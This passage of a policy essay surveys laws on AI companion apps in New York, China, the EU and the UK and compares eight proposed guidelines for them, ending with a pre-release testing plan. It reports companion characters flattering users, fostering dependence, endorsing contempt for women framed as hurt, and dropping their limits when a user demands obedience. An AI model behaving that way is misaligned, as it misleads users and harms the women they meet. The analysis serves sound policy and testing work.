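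Before releasing a new companion, a company must also assess its risks to children, and independent auditors will check whether the company complies. The harms it must assess include unlawful discrimination, which is the closest the law comes to addressing sexism. This category wouldn't obviously cover a character who tells a teenage boy that women are manipulative, because the character isn't discriminating against him.

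The law could affect adults indirectly, because a company must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. An AI girlfriend app that didn't determine its users' ages would have to try to stop its characters from simulating romance with any user.

New York's new law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes further and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve kinds of feature that companies may not offer to under-18s, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The list includes flattery, sexually explicit content, encouragement to keep secrets or withdraw from others, and any suggestion that the AI has a personal relationship with the user. The AI may not present itself as a character who is human, is alive or has human emotions. It also may not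 use personal matters that the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. Under these rules, companies probably could not offer a character like Hannah to under-18s.

One item on New York's list bars replies that the AI frames as its "personal opinions", which conflicts with a common proposal for improving companions by giving them views of their own. If a 16-year-old wrote that girls only care about money, a chatbot that answered "I think that's unfair" might break the law, while one that pointed out that girls care about many different things probably would not. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

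### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. Companies may not provide virtual partners or relatives to minors. With users of any age, they may not cater excessively to the user, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage the user's real relationships, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

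That clause comes closer than anything else in these laws to banning an obedient persona for adults. But it seems to describe one offence with three parts. If so, a character who merely agreed with everything would be legal, because a regulator would have to show that Hannah flattered a man too much, that he became dependent on her and that his relationships suffered.

Companies in China also may not design a companion to replace social contact, and a companion may not keep talking to stop a user from leaving. Companies must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Before launch, they must assess the service's safety and send the results to the provincial regulator. The usual maximum fine is only 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or double that if someone's life or health is harmed, but regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service.

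The rules, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates in full into Japanese, specifically ban content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, but not content that promotes hatred of women. Regulators might be able to act against such content under the broader bans on insulting others and stirring up conflict between groups. The safety assessment covers areas including training data, users' ages, emergencies and complaints, but companies don't have to check whether female characters give in more easily than male ones.

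The European Union's AI Act has no special rules for companions. It requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover an app that used a lonely man's attachment to take his savings, but probably not one that agreed with his complaints about women. None of these rules depends on whether the character is female.

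The European Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the proposal responds to worries that consumer law has not kept up with addictive design, personalisation and interfaces that steer people into choices. Companion apps use all of these, so the proposal may matter more to them than the AI Act does. But the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the text could change considerably.

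British policy has also concentrated on children. In June 2026 the government was preparing restrictions for under-16s that would extend to AI chatbots, according to Stanciuc's *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (2026). In November the regulator, Ofcom, published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), along with research showing that adults as well as children turn to chatbots for companionship (Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026)).

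### Proposals about women, and the companies' own rules

McGlynn and colleagues propose reforms for the United Kingdom that, unlike these laws, take violence against women and girls as their starting point. They want Parliament to extend every duty in the Online Safety Act to all chatbots and to make Ofcom's voluntary guidance on such violence compulsory. They also propose a new AI Safety Act, which would require companies to assess the risk of violence against women and girls specifically. People harmed by a chatbot would be able to sue, and an independent commission would supervise the companies.

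The compulsory risk assessment fits the evidence best. It would make companies look for failures that outsiders have already found, and it is worth doing even if companions have no effect on sexism.

McGlynn and colleagues also propose a new crime of deploying a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. Their example is content that risks serious physical or psychological harm to users. Prosecutors would struggle to apply this offence to a character who encourages a man's contempt for women, because most of the harm would fall on the women he meets, and nobody has shown that such encouragement causes that harm.

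Their most controversial proposal is to review whether criminal law should restrict role-play of incest, rape and child sexual abuse. They argue that role-play can be a rehearsal for abuse. Research on violent pornography gives some support to this idea, but no study has tested it with chatbots. The case for restricting role-play of child sexual abuse is stronger, since many countries already ban some fictional material of that kind without proof that it changes anyone's behaviour.

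The companies' own rules mostly restrict what users may do. Character.AI and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Ani, both place much of the responsibility on the user. Character.AI bans pornography, grooming and sexual harassment. Yet McGlynn and colleagues found incest and rape among its role-play options, and found no public document setting out which abusive scenes the model itself may take part in. xAI prohibits stalking and harassment but doesn't explain how its model recognises or blocks requests for help with either.

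OpenAI publishes more about how its models should behave, in its Model Spec. The version that McGlynn and colleagues examined in early 2026 barred ChatGPT from gratuitous abuse or harassment "unless explicitly instructed to do so". (OpenAI reorganised the document in October.) A novelist writing a cruel character has a good reason to use that exception, but in a companion app, a similar exception would let a user remove any limits the character had.

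Companies tend to treat romance as a setting or a paid feature, as Replika did when it sold the role of romantic partner. The guidelines below are meant to settle what behavior a romantic persona will accept from users, which a rule about who can buy romance doesn't determine.

### Eight guidelines compared

The table assesses eight possible guidelines for voice assistants and companions. The strength column rates the evidence that following each guideline would prevent harm. In the last column, "measured effect" means an experiment found a relevant change in people, "precaution" means harm is plausible but unproven, and "principle" means there is a reason to follow the guideline even if it changes nobody's attitudes.

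| Guideline | Evidence | Strength | Likely cost | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No female default voice | People stereotype gendered machines, but tests of whether a female voice makes listeners more sexist are few and mixed | Weak | Low: one more step at set-up | Principle, some precaution |
| A free choice of voice | Preferences vary, but no study has tested whether choosing a voice affects sexism | None for attitudes | Low: more voices to record | Principle |
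| No flirting or apologising in reply to abuse | A robot that argued back impressed girls and may have slightly weakened one stereotype among boys | Weak | Low for assistants; some companion users lose role-play they want | Principle, some precaution |
| Characters keep their opinions and limits when told to drop them | A sycophantic chatbot made people surer they were right and less willing to repair a relationship | Moderate for quarrels, none for sexism | High: users prefer chatbots that agree | Measured effect and principle |
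| No endorsement of contempt for women, even when the user voices it as hurt | The same experiments, plus evidence that a lifelike manner makes sexist claims more credible to some women | Weak to moderate, and indirect | Medium: the character may mistake grief for hatred | Precaution and principle |
| No discouraging of human contact | Students who talked to an AI about good social interactions reported more contact the next day | Weak to moderate for isolation, none for sexism | Low for users; companies may lose some use | Precaution |
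| No impersonating a real person who rejected the user | In a small test, three apps gave a man reason to doubt a woman's refusal; nobody has measured the effect on users | Weak | Low: users lose one kind of rehearsal | Principle and precaution |
| Tests with lonely and resentful user profiles before release | Scripted conversations have exposed failures that single questions would miss | Moderate for finding faults, none for changing users | Low to medium: staff and computing time | Precaution |

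None of the guidelines is supported by strong evidence, and no experiment has shown that any of them makes adult men less hostile to women. The two about voices have the weakest evidence, although they have had the most public attention. They are still reasonable, because they cost little to adopt and a company needs some justification for giving every customer an assistant with a female voice. A company that wants fewer people to hear a female voice taking orders should assign voices at random, as Google did, rather than rely on users to choose.

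The best reply to abuse is probably short, names the problem and matches its seriousness. If a user calls Hannah stupid, she can tell him not to talk to her like that and return to the subject. If he describes hitting her, she can end the scene. People in the robot experiments disliked refusals that were too harsh or too mild for the request. The same rule should apply to Daniel, partly for fairness and partly because protecting only female characters would treat women as weak, which is close to benevolent sexism.

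### Limits that a user can't switch off

The guideline on opinions and limits has the best evidence, but it also costs companies the most. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people liked and trusted the sycophantic version more, so a company that adopts this guideline alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all companies. China has something like this rule for adults, while California and New York have rules against flattery only for minors.

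A company can reduce this drawback by letting the user choose the character's style while setting a few limits he can't edit on what she will agree to. He could still decide whether Hannah is shy or sarcastic, what she does for a living and whether she likes football. But she wouldn't, for example, approve a plan to turn up uninvited at his ex-girlfriend's home, or drop an objection just because he ordered her to. She could still change her mind if he gave her a good reason, since a character who never did would also be artificial.

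This would also answer part of the moral objection to Hannah, since her user would no longer control everything about her. But the company would still be selling a girlfriend who can't leave, unless it also let her end the relationship. Few companies are likely to allow that, because they could lose paying customers.

### Hurt and contempt

If a man says that his girlfriend lied to him and that all women lie, the guideline applies only to the second claim, because it is about a group. Hannah can agree that being lied to is painful, decline to judge a woman she has heard about only from him, and dispute the generalisation. Replying well gets harder a few messages later, when he presents the same belief as hurt, like the scripted man in Diverting Hate's test. Ideally, she would comfort him without taking back her disagreement.

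If Hannah applies this rule too eagerly and answers every complaint about a woman with a lesson on sexism, lonely men will stop telling her about their lives, and some may go to a forum where nobody objects. Corrections also had no significant overall effect on bias in the largest experiment on them. So the guideline only requires Hannah to avoid endorsing contempt, not to change the man's mind.

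The guideline on human contact is similarly modest. It would stop Hannah from telling a man that he needs nobody else, or from sulking when he goes out with friends, but it wouldn't require her to push him into dating. California and New York laws already cover part of this for minors, and China's ban on designing companions to replace social contact also covers adults.

Impersonation raises a different issue because it involves a real woman who hasn't agreed to it. When a character plays Jess and admits that she secretly wanted the user, the app invents a statement by someone who rejected him. A man may have a good reason to rehearse a difficult conversation, such as an apology to an ex-wife he has children with. A narrower rule could allow that but forbid the character to reverse the person's refusal. However, an app can't easily distinguish a rehearsal from a fantasy, so a complete ban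 on playing people who have rejected the user may be simpler to enforce.

### Will the character keep to its rules?

Making a model follow a guideline is harder than writing one, because training a character to behave well in one kind of conversation doesn't guarantee that it will do so in others. Companions are especially difficult. A developer may train Hannah to reject sexist statements in short, polite conversations, but her user may write his own description of her, flirt with her for three months and bring up the subject late at night after a quarrel. Diverting Hate's test may show the same problem, since the characters argued against an open insult to women but responded with comfort instead when the same belief was presented as pain.

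Tests before release therefore have to cover many contexts, with many conversations in each. If a character fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose Hannah endorses contempt for women in one in 20 conversations. A tester who runs a script once has a 5 per cent chance of catching this, and one who runs it 59 times has a 95 per cent chance. If 300 conversations produce no failures, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent.

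A company could use four scripted men like Diverting Hate's and have each talk to both Hannah and Daniel, using both the standard character description and one written by a user who demands total obedience. That makes 16 combinations, or 4,800 conversations at 300 each. Software can play the men and judge the replies first, while people check a sample of the verdicts. The scripts should run for dozens of messages, and some should start with stored memories of a long relationship.

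The same test would show whether Hannah gives in more often than Daniel. If she fails in 15 per cent of conversations and he fails in 10 per cent, the company needs nearly 700 conversations with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The scripts should also include a woman whose boyfriend has left her and who says that all men are liars, to check whether any failures are just general sycophancy.

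Because training may not work in every context, a company could add a separate program that checks each reply before the user sees it. This program doesn't play the character, so the user can't rewrite its description or use the conversation to change what it allows. It would sometimes block harmless replies, and some users would object to another program reading their private conversations, although the model already processes every word.

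The company would have to repeat the tests after every major update, because an update can change how a model behaves, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o showed. China already requires assessments before release, and California will from July 2027, but California's will cover only risks to children. Once a company had built the tests, adding a resentful adult to the scripts would take little extra work. Outsiders may not learn the results, because California will keep auditors' reports on individual companies confidential.
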